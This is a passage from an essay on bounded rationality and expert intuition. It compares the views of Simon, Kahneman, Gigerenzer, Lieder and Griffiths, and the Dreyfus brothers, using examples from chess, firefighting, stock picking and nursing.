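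This would also bring Simon closer to the pragmatist tradition he had left. *Perspective—Administrative Behavior* argues that his 1947 book set aside the emphasis on habit and emotion that had been central for pragmatists before the war. Barnard had learned from Dewey, one of those pragmatists. When Simon returned to habit forty years later, he described it as stored analysis, which made it look like a by-product of reasoning. But much of what experts know seems to be habit that did not begin as analysis.

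### Emergencies that resemble nothing

In a footnote, Fiori raises a problem that deserves more discussion. Intuition is supposed to help when there is no time to evaluate alternatives. But if an urgent situation is also new, the person has no time for problem-solving and no experience that would let them recognise it, so what guides their response?

Few situations are entirely new. Chess masters recognise the parts of unfamiliar positions, and the lieutenant had probably never seen a woman lying across a road sign, but he knew about harnesses and belts. People also have general responses that require very little knowledge of the situation, such as moving back from something they do not understand. The captain who withdrew his crew from the burning house needed only to notice that something was wrong and remember that outside was safer.

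These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. A familiar part can suggest the wrong action when the whole is new, as the ladder belt did. Moving back doesn't help someone whose only way out is through the danger. In such cases a person may freeze, copy somebody else or guess, and it would be a mistake to call whatever they do recognition just to save the theory.

Simon's argument does not have to cover emergencies that share nothing with an expert's experience. He argues that expert intuition is one procedure for limited minds, and a limited mind can run out of procedures. If experts reliably did well in such emergencies, that would count against his account of intuition, because they would have to be drawing on something other than stored patterns. Such a case would be hard to find, though, since after almost any success someone can point to a resemblance with the past.

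### What keeps the concept from covering everything

Bounded rationality now includes conscious problem-solving, satisficing, snap decisions and habits people pick up from where they live, so it may seem to include every useful habit. Simon sometimes encouraged this broad reading. Fiori notes his remark that organisms adapt and survive "as if they were rational", a description that would also fit animals such as moths. Petracca (2015) says in *A tale of paradigm clash* that the term has never had a completely stable meaning, partly because Simon himself used it inconsistently.

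In his essay "What Is Bounded Rationality?", the economist Reinhard Selten decided against limiting bounded rationality to conscious decisions. He saw why one might want to exclude automatic routines such as walking, where people do not decide after each step which leg to move next, and driving, where learners attend closely to details that later become automatic. But he thought it was difficult to separate them, because thinking also depends on automatic routines. People can decide what to think about, while most of the process that produces their thoughts stays hidden from them. This is a strong point against defining bounded rationality by awareness, since even a chess player who calculates consciously cannot say why one move came to mind and another did not.

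Petracca's distinction between two versions of Simon's idea is more useful here. In the narrow version, which became the usual one in economics, bounded rationality means only that people have limited knowledge and computing power. The wide version combines the person's limits with the structure of the task, and Newell and Simon compared the two to the blades of a pair of scissors, which only cut together. People with limited minds take both good and bad shortcuts, so the narrow version cannot distinguish them. Under the wide version, a shortcut is good if it suits the task.

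Together with the replies to the other objections, this suggests four conditions for counting an automatic response as boundedly rational:

- **Goal.** The response depends on what the person is trying to do, and would tend to change if the goal changed.
- **Economy.** It replaces computation that the person could not carry out, or could not afford, in the situation.
- **Learning.** The person acquired it from experience or teaching that could have exposed a bad response, in a setting where the cues carry real information.
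- **Correction.** If something does not fit and there is time, the person can interrupt the response and think.

A blink does not meet the goal or learning conditions, and as far as anyone knows, neither does a moth's flight towards a lamp. A gambler's faith in a lucky number does not meet the learning condition. Skilled driving meets all the conditions, and perhaps walking does too. Some people will find this too generous, but Selten's point was that there is no sharp boundary here, and a concept with a blurred edge can still exclude a good deal. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. For example, an expert may have learned from excellent feedback but have only a second to correct a mistake.

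### A commander, a chess master and a stock picker

The lieutenant at the overpass meets all four conditions. He wanted to get the woman down without losing any of his crew, and he rejected two devices because they threatened that goal. He had less than a minute. He had learned about the equipment through training and use, and he checked each idea by imagining it. The belt failed, but his choice can still be boundedly rational because the conditions concern how he chose. His choice would be harder to call boundedly rational if he had skipped the check with minutes to spare, or if he had ignored the fact that belts had slipped before.

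A chess master in rapid play has had better feedback than any commander, because every game ends in a result and the master can study the moves afterwards. In the passage that Farnam Street reprints, Simon says that grandmasters generally form an idea of the best move within five seconds and end up preferring it four times out of five. He says that when they have to play very fast, they may drop below grandmaster level but almost always stay at master level. Simon gives no evidence for these figures in the passage, and they should not be applied to ordinary players, who usually abandoned their first move in the most recent study. The master's main weakness in rapid play is in correcting a first idea, because there is no time to look ahead. Acting on recognition is still reasonable, since a player who stops to calculate every move will lose on time.

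A stock picker might read about a company, feel sure that its shares will rise, and buy them. The feeling comes quickly, and the picker cannot fully explain it. It may well be recognition in the psychological sense, because the company resembles others that did well. The decision counts as boundedly rational on the narrow version of the concept, because the picker has a goal and saves a great deal of computation.

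If public information is already in the price, the resemblance a stock picker notices predicts little or nothing, and the picker learns the wrong lesson from results. Suppose 1,000 pickers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. After five years, about 31 of them will have beaten it every time, and each will feel that solid experience supports the next hunch. Their memories work like the chess master's, but they have stored coincidences rather than knowledge. Simon's argument therefore does not cover them, because its second premise is about access to what a person knows.

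One person's choices can be rational and another's irrational even when the same kind of process produced both. This may seem unfair, since the picker could not feel the difference. But the picker could have kept a record of every purchase, including the bad ones, and compared the total return with that of a fund that tracks the market. Five years would probably be too short to prove skill, but long enough for the picker to notice that they had become confident well before they had evidence to justify their confidence.

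## What later theories of bounded rationality make of intuition

Three later theories of bounded rationality apply to both the chess master's quick move and the stock picker's hunch, but they have different standards for judging them. One is based on the thoughts that come most easily to mind, another on simple rules and the environments they suit, and the third on the time and effort that thinking takes.

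### The thoughts that come to mind first

Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, places intuition between perception and reasoning. Intuition is automatic, like seeing, but it can deal with language, the past and the future, as reasoning does. He calls a judgment intuitive if it directly reflects an impression that came to mind automatically. By this definition intuition requires no experience, so a beginner's first idea is as intuitive as the baking time that Simon's cook names.

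What comes to mind depends on accessibility, Kahneman's term for how easily a person can think of something. Someone looking at a tower of blocks sees its height at once, but has to work out how much floor the blocks would cover if laid side by side. Practice makes useful responses more accessible, so a chess master looking at a board notices different things from a novice.

In this theory, people's rationality is bounded because they don't always think of what they know when they need it, and because they check their impressions only lightly. In a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, but half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong. They could surely have done the arithmetic, so most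 of them presumably never checked their answer.

Many errors of intuition come from what Kahneman and Frederick call attribute substitution. A person has to judge one thing, such as a probability, but instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, without noticing the switch. In one experiment, people read about an invented graduate student, Tom W., who liked order, wrote dull prose with flashes of science fiction, and had little sympathy for others. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

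The researchers had written Tom's description to fit the smaller fields. They also told the third group that a psychologist had written it while Tom was still at school, using tests of doubtful validity. Students who took this seriously would have relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, the group's average rankings for likelihood matched the rankings for resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97), even though resemblance and estimated size correlated at −0.65. The students had apparently answered the easier question of whom Tom resembled. These are group averages, so some students may have reasoned differently, but there cannot have been many.

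In this theory, skill and bias both work by making one answer so accessible that the alternatives don't come to mind. Kahneman applies this to Klein's fire captains, who usually think of only one option and so have nothing to make them hesitate. In his view, people feel doubt only when they notice that they could think incompatible things about the same matter. A captain's good idea and a student's bad guess about Tom can therefore feel equally certain. They differ in how the answer became accessible, which is why Kahneman and Klein later asked about cues and opportunities to learn them.

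Kahneman mostly judges intuitions by rules that people accept on reflection, such as the laws of probability. He predicts that people will override an intuition that breaks such a rule if they think of the rule in time. This standard works well for the Tom W. problem, but it is little help at a fire, where a commander can obey every law of probability and still send a crew onto a weak floor. Kahneman accepts that most intuitive behaviour is skilled and successful, but his theory explains why the commander doesn't hesitate much better than it explains why the commander's first idea is usually workable.

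The theory also risks circularity, since researchers could call any answer "accessible" just because people gave it. Kahneman concedes that there is no general theory of accessibility, but replies that researchers can measure it separately, for example by how fast people answer and how much a second task slows them down. He also expects people to make more intuitive errors under time pressure or while doing a second task, because both interfere with checking.

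### Rules that suit an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks much more highly of intuition. In *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, the first chapter of his book *The Intelligence of Intuition* (2023), he defines an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience, appears quickly in consciousness, and has an unconscious rationale. He argues that people produce such feelings by unconsciously using heuristics, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. A baseball outfielder, for example, can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He doesn't need to calculate where it will land, and he may not know that he is following a rule. Once researchers had identified the rule, coaches could teach it to beginners.

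Gigerenzer rejects theories that pair fast thinking with error and slow thinking with reason, because people can follow the same rule consciously or unconsciously. He cites a review of 75 studies in which people's use of intuition and their use of analysis were uncorrelated. If the two were opposite ends of a single scale, people who did more of one should have done less of the other. This is a good argument against such a scale, but a weaker one against Kahneman, who thinks deliberate thought plays some part in every judgment, even if only to accept an intuition.

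Part of the disagreement is about the word "intuition". Gigerenzer reserves it for judgments based on long experience, so a student's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle hardly counts. He complains that experiments on bias mostly give people unfamiliar tasks and no chance to learn, and says that people's intuitions about chance are fairly good when they can learn. That is a reasonable objection to using these experiments to judge experts, but limiting the word to experienced judgments makes intuition look good by leaving out many of its failures.

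The two also disagree about facts, in particular whether experts do better by thinking longer. Gigerenzer says that handball players did not choose better with another 45 seconds to think. Experienced golfers holed more putts with only three seconds than with unlimited time. He also says that the first move chess masters thought of was "nearly always the best one". But first ideas were less reliable among the mostly weaker players in the 2026 study by Raab, Klenk and colleagues, and Moxley and colleagues found that even experts improved their moves in tactical problems by thinking longer. Further thought may be more harmful in golf than in chess because attention can disrupt a practised movement such as a putt.

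Gigerenzer places the bounds on rationality in the world as well as in the mind. People can give full attention to only one task at a time. They also face problems where nobody knows all the possible outcomes, where no computer can find the best solution, or where the things at stake have no common measure. So he judges a rule by how well it works in a particular environment. He calls this ecological rationality, which Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe as a fit between the structures of the mind and the environment. No rule is rational everywhere, so a fire commander's habits could be rational in wooden houses but not in steel towers.

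Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make the stronger claim that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. Someone who tries to use every detail of past cases will also pick up coincidences that won't recur. A complicated rule can therefore predict new cases worse than a simple one, even if it fits the past cases better.

### Choosing the name one knows

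Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic, the recognition heuristic, differs from the recognition of situations that Simon described. It applies when someone has to decide which of two things has more of some quality, such as which of two cities has more people, and has heard of only one of them. The rule is to choose that one. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, call it arguably the most frugal of all heuristics, because it relies on a pattern of missing knowledge.

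Gigerenzer's research group discovered the recognition heuristic by accident. *The recognition heuristic* (Goldstein, 2011) recounts that a colleague needed a hard and an easy set of questions for German students, so he asked them about the populations of American and German cities. The students did slightly better on the American ones. They had heard of nearly all the German cities, but could often answer an American question by picking the only city they recognized. In a later test, about 60% of American students knew that Detroit was larger than Milwaukee, compared with 90% of Germans. When the BBC asked its listeners the same question, 65% in New York and 82% in London answered correctly. The BBC test was informal, and results for a single pair of cities prove little about cities in general.

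A calculation shows how knowing less can help. Suppose someone has heard of half the cities in a large country. When exactly one city in a question is familiar, choosing it is right 80% of the time. When both are familiar, the person's other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time, and when neither is, guessing is right 50% of the time. Half of all pairs contain one familiar city, a quarter contain two and a quarter contain none, so the person's accuracy is

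0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 67.5%

Someone who has heard of every city gets only 60% right. The advantage depends on familiarity being a better guide than knowledge about the cities. If that knowledge were right 90% of the time, the person who had heard of every city would do much better.

An expert usually cannot use the recognition heuristic. Goldstein's example is a bet on a match between the tennis players Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. Someone who has heard only of Roddick can bet on him and will probably win, since by 2010 he had won 24 of the 25 sets they had played. A tennis expert has heard of both, so the heuristic gives no answer, and the expert has to use other information, such as the players' rankings or past results. Likewise, the fire lieutenant at the overpass knew the harness, the strap and the belt. Recognition in Simon's sense gave him access to what he knew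 about them, whereas the recognition heuristic uses only the fact that a name is familiar.

People also apply the heuristic selectively. Some audiences outside the United States chose Milwaukee even though they hadn't heard of it, because they suspected a trick question. Goldstein reports that people follow the rule more often when familiarity is a good guide. A substantial share follow it consistently even when they know something that points the other way, while others seem to use different strategies that researchers don't understand well.

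Among Gigerenzer's heuristics, "choose the first option that comes to mind" is the closest to Klein's model. Gigerenzer calls it the fluency heuristic, although Goldstein uses that name for choosing whichever of two familiar things one recognises faster. The rule specifies when a handball player should stop thinking, but it does not explain why a pass to the right came to mind before a shot at goal. Explaining that requires an account of stored patterns and their links to actions, so in expert choice the heuristic depends on something like Simon's theory of recognition.

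Kahneman could describe the recognition heuristic as attribute substitution, since people judge a city's size by how familiar it is. But he would look first for the errors this substitution causes, while Gigerenzer would ask where the heuristic works. Gigerenzer's version has the advantage of being easier to prove wrong, because it states exactly when the rule applies and what people will choose.

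### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with the fact that thinking uses up time and mental resources that people could spend on something else. The best procedure for a limited mind is therefore the one with the highest value after subtracting this cost:

net value = expected value of the result − expected cost of thinking

The bounds are the mental operations people can carry out, how long each takes, and limits such as working memory capacity. Intuition needs no special definition in this approach. Skilled recognition is one procedure among others, and it takes little effort to use because the expert has already put in years of practice.

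Suppose a doctor can give a stored answer in one second and be right 85% of the time, or work through the possibilities for 60 seconds and be right 95% of the time. A right answer is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each second costs c points. The net values are

recognition: 85 − c

search: 95 − 60c

A doctor might be right 85% of the time by recognition, which takes one second, and 95% of the time by search, which takes 60. If a right answer is worth 100 points, recognition is better when each second of delay loses more than about 0.17 points. At 0.1 points a second, recognition scores 84.9 and search 89. At 0.5, recognition scores 84.5 and search 65. If a right answer were worth 1,000 points, recognition would be better only if each second lost more than about 1.7 points. The same doctor can therefore be right to answer at once in a crowded emergency room but wrong to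 do so in a quiet clinic, where delay matters less.

The doctor could also search only when a case seems unfamiliar. Suppose four in five cases are familiar, and the stored answer is right in 95% of these and 45% of the others, which is still 85% overall. If the doctor can tell them apart, and search is right 95% of the time in both, searching only in the unfamiliar cases gives 95% accuracy in an average of 13 seconds (1 + 0.2 × 60). This is better than always searching, however much a second is worth, and better than never searching unless a second is worth more than about 0.83 points of accuracy. Noticing that something doesn't fit can therefore be very valuable, even if it doesn't help the doctor find the answer. But the calculation assumes that the doctor notices every unfamiliar case, and people often miss the ones that look ordinary.

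This approach can explain some behaviour that otherwise looks foolish. In Simon's guessing experiment, people matched their guesses to how often each symbol appeared instead of always choosing the likelier one. People would show this pattern if they imagined one possible outcome each time and bet on it. According to work that Lieder and Griffiths review, deciding from a single imagined outcome gives the highest rate of reward when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. Imagining more outcomes is worthwhile when the stakes are higher, and people do choose the likelier option more often when they can win more money.

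However, people do not always strike the best balance between making good decisions and saving time. In a set of planning tasks, they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off, and their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. In some perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, people collect more evidence than is worth their time, contrary to the common complaint that people think too little.

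### Stored values and planning

Research on animal learning offers a more detailed account of how practice reduces the computation needed to make a choice. Daw, Niv and Dayan's 2005 paper *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* distinguishes two ways of estimating an action's value. In planning, an animal thinks ahead to the action's consequences and judges them by their current value. Alternatively, it can store a single number for how much reward the action has brought in the long run, and look this up when choosing. Looking up a stored value is fast, but the number doesn't record which outcome made the action good.

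A standard experiment distinguishes these. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. Researchers then make the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat is given access to the lever again, pressing it delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn from new results. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, Edward Tolman's theory that animals learn which outcome an action brings predicts that the rat will press less. Edward Thorndike's older theory, in which reward strengthens a response, predicts that the rat will keep pressing.

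Both were right under different conditions. After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, but after long training on a simple task they keep pressing. If there are two actions and two kinds of food, even well-trained rats adjust. Daw and colleagues explain this with a model in which the animal uses either planning or stored values, whichever gives the more certain estimate. Early on, planning is more reliable because it makes better use of a few experiences. With long practice on a simple task, stored values become dependable, while planning is still open to error at every step.

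We can therefore recognize a stored value by how slowly behavior adjusts when goals change. Suppose the stored value of pressing the lever is 1, the food is now worth 0, and each new experience closes a fifth of the gap. The value falls to 0.8 after one experience, 0.64 after two and 0.51 after three. An animal that plans can stop pressing as soon as it knows it doesn't want the food.

Daw and colleagues conclude that both methods pursue the same rational ends, and contrast this with economic theories in which impulsive or emotional influences disrupt rational thought. This supports Simon's view that a habitual response can be a sensible procedure for a limited mind. A rat that presses a lever for food it doesn't want is making a mistake, but the mistake may be a side effect of a method that usually saves effort.

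Expert recognition is probably more than a stored value. A fire commander who recognises a situation also knows what to aim for and what should happen next, and a single number could not contain all of that. Changing a chess player's goal from a win to a draw would help show how far experts rely on stored values. Players who rely on them should keep thinking of attacking moves at first and adjust over many games. If players change at once, they may be planning, or they may have learned productions that include the goal. Allowing only a second or two per move would help distinguish these two explanations, because it leaves little time to plan.

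People can also combine planning with habit by planning a few steps ahead and then using a stored value for the position they reach, much as chess players do when they recognise an imagined position as winning. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people adjust the mix to how much time they have.

### Whether this brings optimisation back

Simon doubted in 1955 that people could work out the best time to stop searching, and choosing the best way to think looks even harder. If a doctor had to calculate the net value of every possible way of reaching a diagnosis, the calculation could take longer than the diagnosis itself, and the doctor would first have to decide how long to spend calculating.

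Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already equipped them with procedures that take little effort to use. The doctor uses one. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of shopping for a low price, by contrast, the shopper has to work out how long to keep looking. Lieder and Griffiths also don't expect anyone to be perfectly adapted. They relax the standard to the best procedure given what experience and evolution have revealed about the environment.

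The reply removes the need for endless calculation, since a blitz player who has lost many games on time can learn to move quickly without estimating what a second is worth. But the theory then depends on how well people have learned, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that people adapt only if they have enough relevant experience and their mistakes matter. Commanders rarely face fires in towers that have lost their heat shielding, so there is no reason to expect them to handle one in a close to optimal way.

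Researchers still have to optimise by listing the procedures a mind could use, quantifying the mental resources each requires, and calculating which is best. By adding another mental limitation whenever a prediction fails, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths recognise this danger and recommend measuring the limits independently and testing each model on results it was not designed to explain. They present their approach as a way of generating hypotheses about the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

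So optimisation has returned as a tool for researchers and a standard for judging decisions, though not as something people do in their heads. This departs from Simon, since Lieder and Griffiths derive their standard from expected utility theory, which he wanted to replace. They treat satisficing as rational where it is the best use of limited resources. Simon's house seller does not need to prove this to accept a good offer, but without that proof it is hard to say whether the seller's standard was too low.

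### Predictions that separate the theories

All three theories can explain why an expert with little time acts on the first idea in a familiar situation. Their predictions differ more when something changes. The theorists do not state all the predictions below in this form, but the predictions follow fairly naturally from the theories.

| What changes | Kahneman | Gigerenzer | Lieder and Griffiths |
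|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer becomes more valuable | Little improvement unless people think of a rule that corrects them | Little change if the same simple rule still suits the environment | People think longer where more thought improves the answer |
| A familiar cue stops being useful | People keep using it unless something alerts them | People switch rules as they learn that it fails | People switch as they learn, and sooner when mistakes cost more |
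| Experts have more time than they need | Some corrections, usually too small | Often no improvement, and sometimes worse choices | No loss on average, because people can stop thinking |

The effect of money on guessing supports resource rationality's prediction about valuable answers. It is not decisive, because Kahneman could point out that a larger prize might also make people check their intuitions more carefully.

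The evidence is mixed on whether people stop using cues that don't work. People rely less on the recognition heuristic where familiarity is a poor guide, as Gigerenzer would expect. But the students who judged Tom W. followed a description even after the researchers had given them reasons to distrust it. People may learn to distrust a cue more from being wrong than from being warned. If so, feedback on their guesses about a few dozen real students should change such judgments more than another warning that the tests are unreliable.

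The golfers are a problem for resource rationality because they spent more time and putted worse. They may have adapted to ordinary play, where nobody tells them how long to take, but golfers normally have some choice about when to putt, so they should have learned not to waste time on thoughts that harm their game. The golf result is also hard to extend to expertise in general, because chess experts can improve their moves by thinking.

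A chess experiment could compare the theories more directly by offering some players ten times the prize for solving the same positions under the same time limit. If players weigh accuracy against the time it takes, the larger prize should make them think longer about positions where their first idea is unreliable, but hardly change how they play those where it is almost always right. If they take longer over every position, or over none, they are not using their time as resource rationality predicts.

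## Whether choosing without stated reasons can be rational

In theories of bounded rationality, whether a choice is rational depends on how the person made it or how well such choices tend to turn out, and the person doesn't have to explain it. But in everyday use, and for many philosophers, being able to give reasons is a large part of being rational.

Suppose a neonatal nurse asks a doctor to examine an infant because she believes the baby is developing an infection, but she doesn't know how she can tell. Her goal and her belief make sense of the request, though she cannot give grounds for the belief. The captain who ordered his crew out of the burning house could say even less, because he knew only that something felt wrong. Their choices might be rational, irrational or neither.

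### Five stages from novice to expert

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus chose "neither". Their argument starts from an account of how people acquire skills, which they first proposed in 1980. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, restate it with examples from driving:

1. A novice applies rules to features that require no driving experience to recognise, such as keeping a certain distance at a certain speed.
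2. An advanced beginner also responds to signs that only experience teaches, such as the way another driver's head tilts while texting.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal, which determines what matters. On a curved motorway exit, she considers her speed, the road surface and the cars around her, concludes that she is going too fast, and then decides how to slow down.
4. A proficient driver feels at once that he is going too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
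5. An expert driver feels the same thing, and his foot comes off the accelerator.

Later versions of the Dreyfus skill model add a mastery stage, for people who keep trying new ways of seeing a situation even if they perform worse for a while. Rousse and Dreyfus think people get beyond competence only if they care about the results, enjoying their successes and brooding over their failures.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used "rational" to mean calculative. A person who is rational in this sense consciously breaks a situation into parts and combines them to reach a decision. On their account, competent people therefore act rationally, but "experts act arationally", meaning neither rationally nor irrationally. Gobet (2018) quotes this phrase in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*.

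Hubert Dreyfus argued mainly from what skilled action is like for the person doing it. He thought that a chess master who plays an intuitive move may be unable to give a reason for it because there is none. He also liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. One could reply that experts still follow the rules they learned as beginners, but unconsciously. According to *Battle of Myths* (2019), Dreyfus compared this reply to assuming that a cyclist's training wheels must still be there but invisible.

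The comparison with training wheels shows that people can outgrow the rules they learned with, but not that experts have done so. A cyclist can see that the training wheels are gone, whereas following a rule unconsciously might feel like following no rule. The comparison does count against Simon's remark that intuitions are analyses frozen into habit. It hardly weakens his main theory, because, as Gobet points out, people can learn to link patterns to actions without ever having followed a conscious rule.

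If reasons play no role in expert action, it is also hard to say what makes it intentional. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to intentional actions. In *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler admit that Dreyfus's experts can seem like iron filings among magnets. They defend him by describing two drives to work. On Monday the driver attends to the road and changes gear smoothly. On Tuesday she is absorbed in an argument with her spouse by text message, grinds the gears, and arrives at work even though she has an appointment across town. They argue that Monday's drive is skilled, intentional action and Tuesday's is not, and that the difference lies in what absorbs her.

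This distinguishes the drives, but it doesn't answer "Why?". On Monday the driver could easily answer that she slowed down because she was going too fast. Like the nurse, she can say what she was responding to, even if she can't explain how she judged it. Dreyfus seems to infer from the lack of one kind of reason that experts have no reasons at all.

### Whether experts deliberate

Some of the Dreyfuses' claims are about what experts do, so researchers can test them. Gobet and Chassy object that there is little evidence for distinct stages, and that people can be experts in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that someone's level varies with the situation. In that case, a stage describes a performance rather than a person. This is more plausible, but it makes the theory less informative about how people develop.

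Gobet and Chassy also point to physics, where novices sort problems by surface features, such as an inclined plane, and experts sort them by abstract principles, such as conservation of energy. They say the Dreyfuses' theory implies that abstract thought declines with expertise. The Dreyfuses could answer that an expert simply sees that a problem involves conservation of energy, much as an expert driver feels his speed.

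The Dreyfus brothers find it harder to explain why chess masters spend minutes thinking about a move, and play worse when a second task occupies their attention. In 2018 Gobet accused the brothers of ignoring the evidence that experts search. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"* (Dreyfus and Rousse, 2018). They said Gobet had overlooked the opening words of the brothers' main claim: "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions." They said he had also overlooked a section of the same book on "deliberative rationality", in which a chess master works through sequences of moves and judges the resulting positions intuitively.

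Gobet replied that the Dreyfus brothers' book contradicts itself, because it also says that experts' deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving". He added that one of the positions de Groot used was quite normal. Several players noticed that it resembled positions they knew, but they still searched. Their search is strong evidence against the brothers' view, because the position met the brothers' own condition that things are proceeding normally.

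Rousse and Dreyfus now distinguish more carefully between two kinds of deliberation. Experts deliberate "calculatively" when they have no intuitive view of the situation, or when their view no longer fits it. For example, an American driving in England for the first time may need constant reminders of which side traffic comes from. Experts deliberate "perspectivally" when they already have an intuitive view and try to improve it, for instance by attending to details that seem unimportant.

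Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example of perspectival deliberation is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in 1949. Wagner Dodge was leading his crew uphill through tall grass as a wildfire gained on them. He set fire to the grass around them and ordered everyone to lie down where it had burned. The others thought he had gone mad. Dodge survived in the ashes, but 13 of the crew died. Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that he had vaguely sensed that the grass might matter, and that when he focused on it he suddenly saw it as a means of escape. He could equally have reasoned that a fire cannot burn without fuel, and their account does not rule this out. The case also shows why stated reasons can matter even when a choice is sound, since Dodge's crew may have needed an explanation to follow him, even though he didn't need one to save himself.

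Tsai (2022), in *Beyond intuitive know-how*, explains that in the Dreyfus brothers' scheme, deliberation takes place only below the level of expertise or above it, in mastery. They could therefore dismiss any example of a deliberating expert by saying that the person wasn't acting as an expert at the time. But this would make their claim that experts don't deliberate trivial, because it would be true by definition.

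Tsai also describes a better defence, which is that deliberation adds nothing when intuition has already produced a successful action. But people often can't tell in advance whether their intuition will succeed, and even chess experts can improve on their first choice by thinking longer.

Byrd observes in *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* that both sides accept that experts sometimes deliberate, and neither says they always must. The philosopher Barbara Montero claims only that experts "frequently" plan, deliberate or monitor themselves when all is going well. Wayne Christensen and two colleagues, whose theory Tsai summarises, propose that conscious control mostly handles strategy while automatic processes carry it out. For example, a driver might change gear without thinking while working out how to avoid a traffic jam. The two sides still disagree, mainly about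 how often experts deliberate and how much deliberating helps them.

### Reasons the expert can state

Montero and the chess master Cory Evans argued in 2011 that even a chess expert's intuitions are rational. They drew on the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that people use the same conceptual capacities in perception and action as in explicit reasoning. Gobet says Montero and Evans think that experts consciously follow rules of thumb and can always justify their moves.

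In one example, a chess player recognises a position from a well-known opening, the Dragon variation of the Sicilian Defence, and instantly sees that a sacrifice on the h-file, a column at the edge of the board, will lead to checkmate. The player can also say why the move should work: such sacrifices "inevitably" lead to mate in positions of that kind.

A rule of thumb can give a chess player a good reason to consider a sacrifice, but not enough to justify playing it, since one misplaced piece can spoil a standard combination. A club player could cite the same rule. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a chess player who teaches an opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all perfectly but still plays stupidly. A master also has to know when a rule applies, which is often the hardest part to put into words. Montero and Evans accept some of this. They say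 that games between grandmasters depend on exceptions to specific rules of thumb, and that calculation and intuition also play a part.

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and about 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

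Shoppers choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to prefer one pair, so their mistakes about why they chose it are weak evidence about experts. But experts make similar mistakes. The chess players who said they were looking for a quicker checkmate kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one. Their eye movements are a reason to think that players are radically mistaken about their own thoughts during a game, at least when a familiar solution is available, although Montero and Evans see no such reason.

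Researchers could test whether a stated reason influenced a chess player's choice by changing the position. If she says she sacrificed because of the open h-file, they could close the file and see whether she still wants to sacrifice. They could also change a detail she considers irrelevant. If that alone stops her from thinking of the sacrifice, her explanation was incomplete.

### Deciding and justifying

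A mistaken explanation doesn't make a choice bad. A chess player might think of a sacrifice because the position resembles an old game, and later prove by calculation that it wins. The calculation justifies the move although it played no part in the decision. According to Gobet, experts decide by combining unstated knowledge, explicit knowledge and search, but justify their decisions with conscious rules and the results of analysis.

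Gobet holds that experts are boundedly rational. They cannot always justify what they do, because some of the cues they respond to are unconscious or hard to describe, but they still make sensible use of a limited mind. Gobet also says that experts' rationality is limited in that they sometimes make mistakes. This is less convincing, since even a perfectly rational gambler loses some bets.

In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012), Gobet calls both Hubert Dreyfus's view and Montero and Evans's too extreme, and complains that both sides ignore emotion. The complaint about emotion is unfair to the Dreyfuses, judging by Rousse and Dreyfus's account, in which nobody becomes an expert without joy and regret.

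Recent evidence supports the claim that strong players quickly grasp a position as a whole. In *Intuition in chess*, 63 players, ranging from candidate master to world class, judged positions after seeing them briefly. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. The result fits both Dreyfus's view that experts perceive situations holistically and Gobet's theory that they recognise large templates. It doesn't show that the players were unable to give reasons for their judgments.

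### Two meanings of knowing how

Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in English. Gobet reports Christopher Winch's point that "She knows how to do it" can mean either that she can do it or that she can explain how it is done. French has separate expressions for the two meanings, *savoir faire* and *savoir comment faire*, as does German, with *können* and *wissen wie*. The neonatal nurses could recognise an infection before they could explain how they did it.

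Philosophers also dispute whether practical knowledge is a form of factual knowledge. Intellectualists think it is, but Ryle thought it was not, because someone can know all the relevant facts and still lack the skill. The nurses' case gives some support to both views, because interviews turned much of their skill into facts that others could learn, but knowing those facts does not guarantee noticing the cues.

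The interviews also create a problem for the view that a rational choice requires stated reasons. Suppose a nurse learns to name her cues during an interview, but still chooses exactly as she did before. It would be odd if the interview had made her choices rational. If she need only be able to state her reasons with enough help, then her earlier choices were rational too, although she could not explain them at the time.

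### Reliable judgments and accessible grounds

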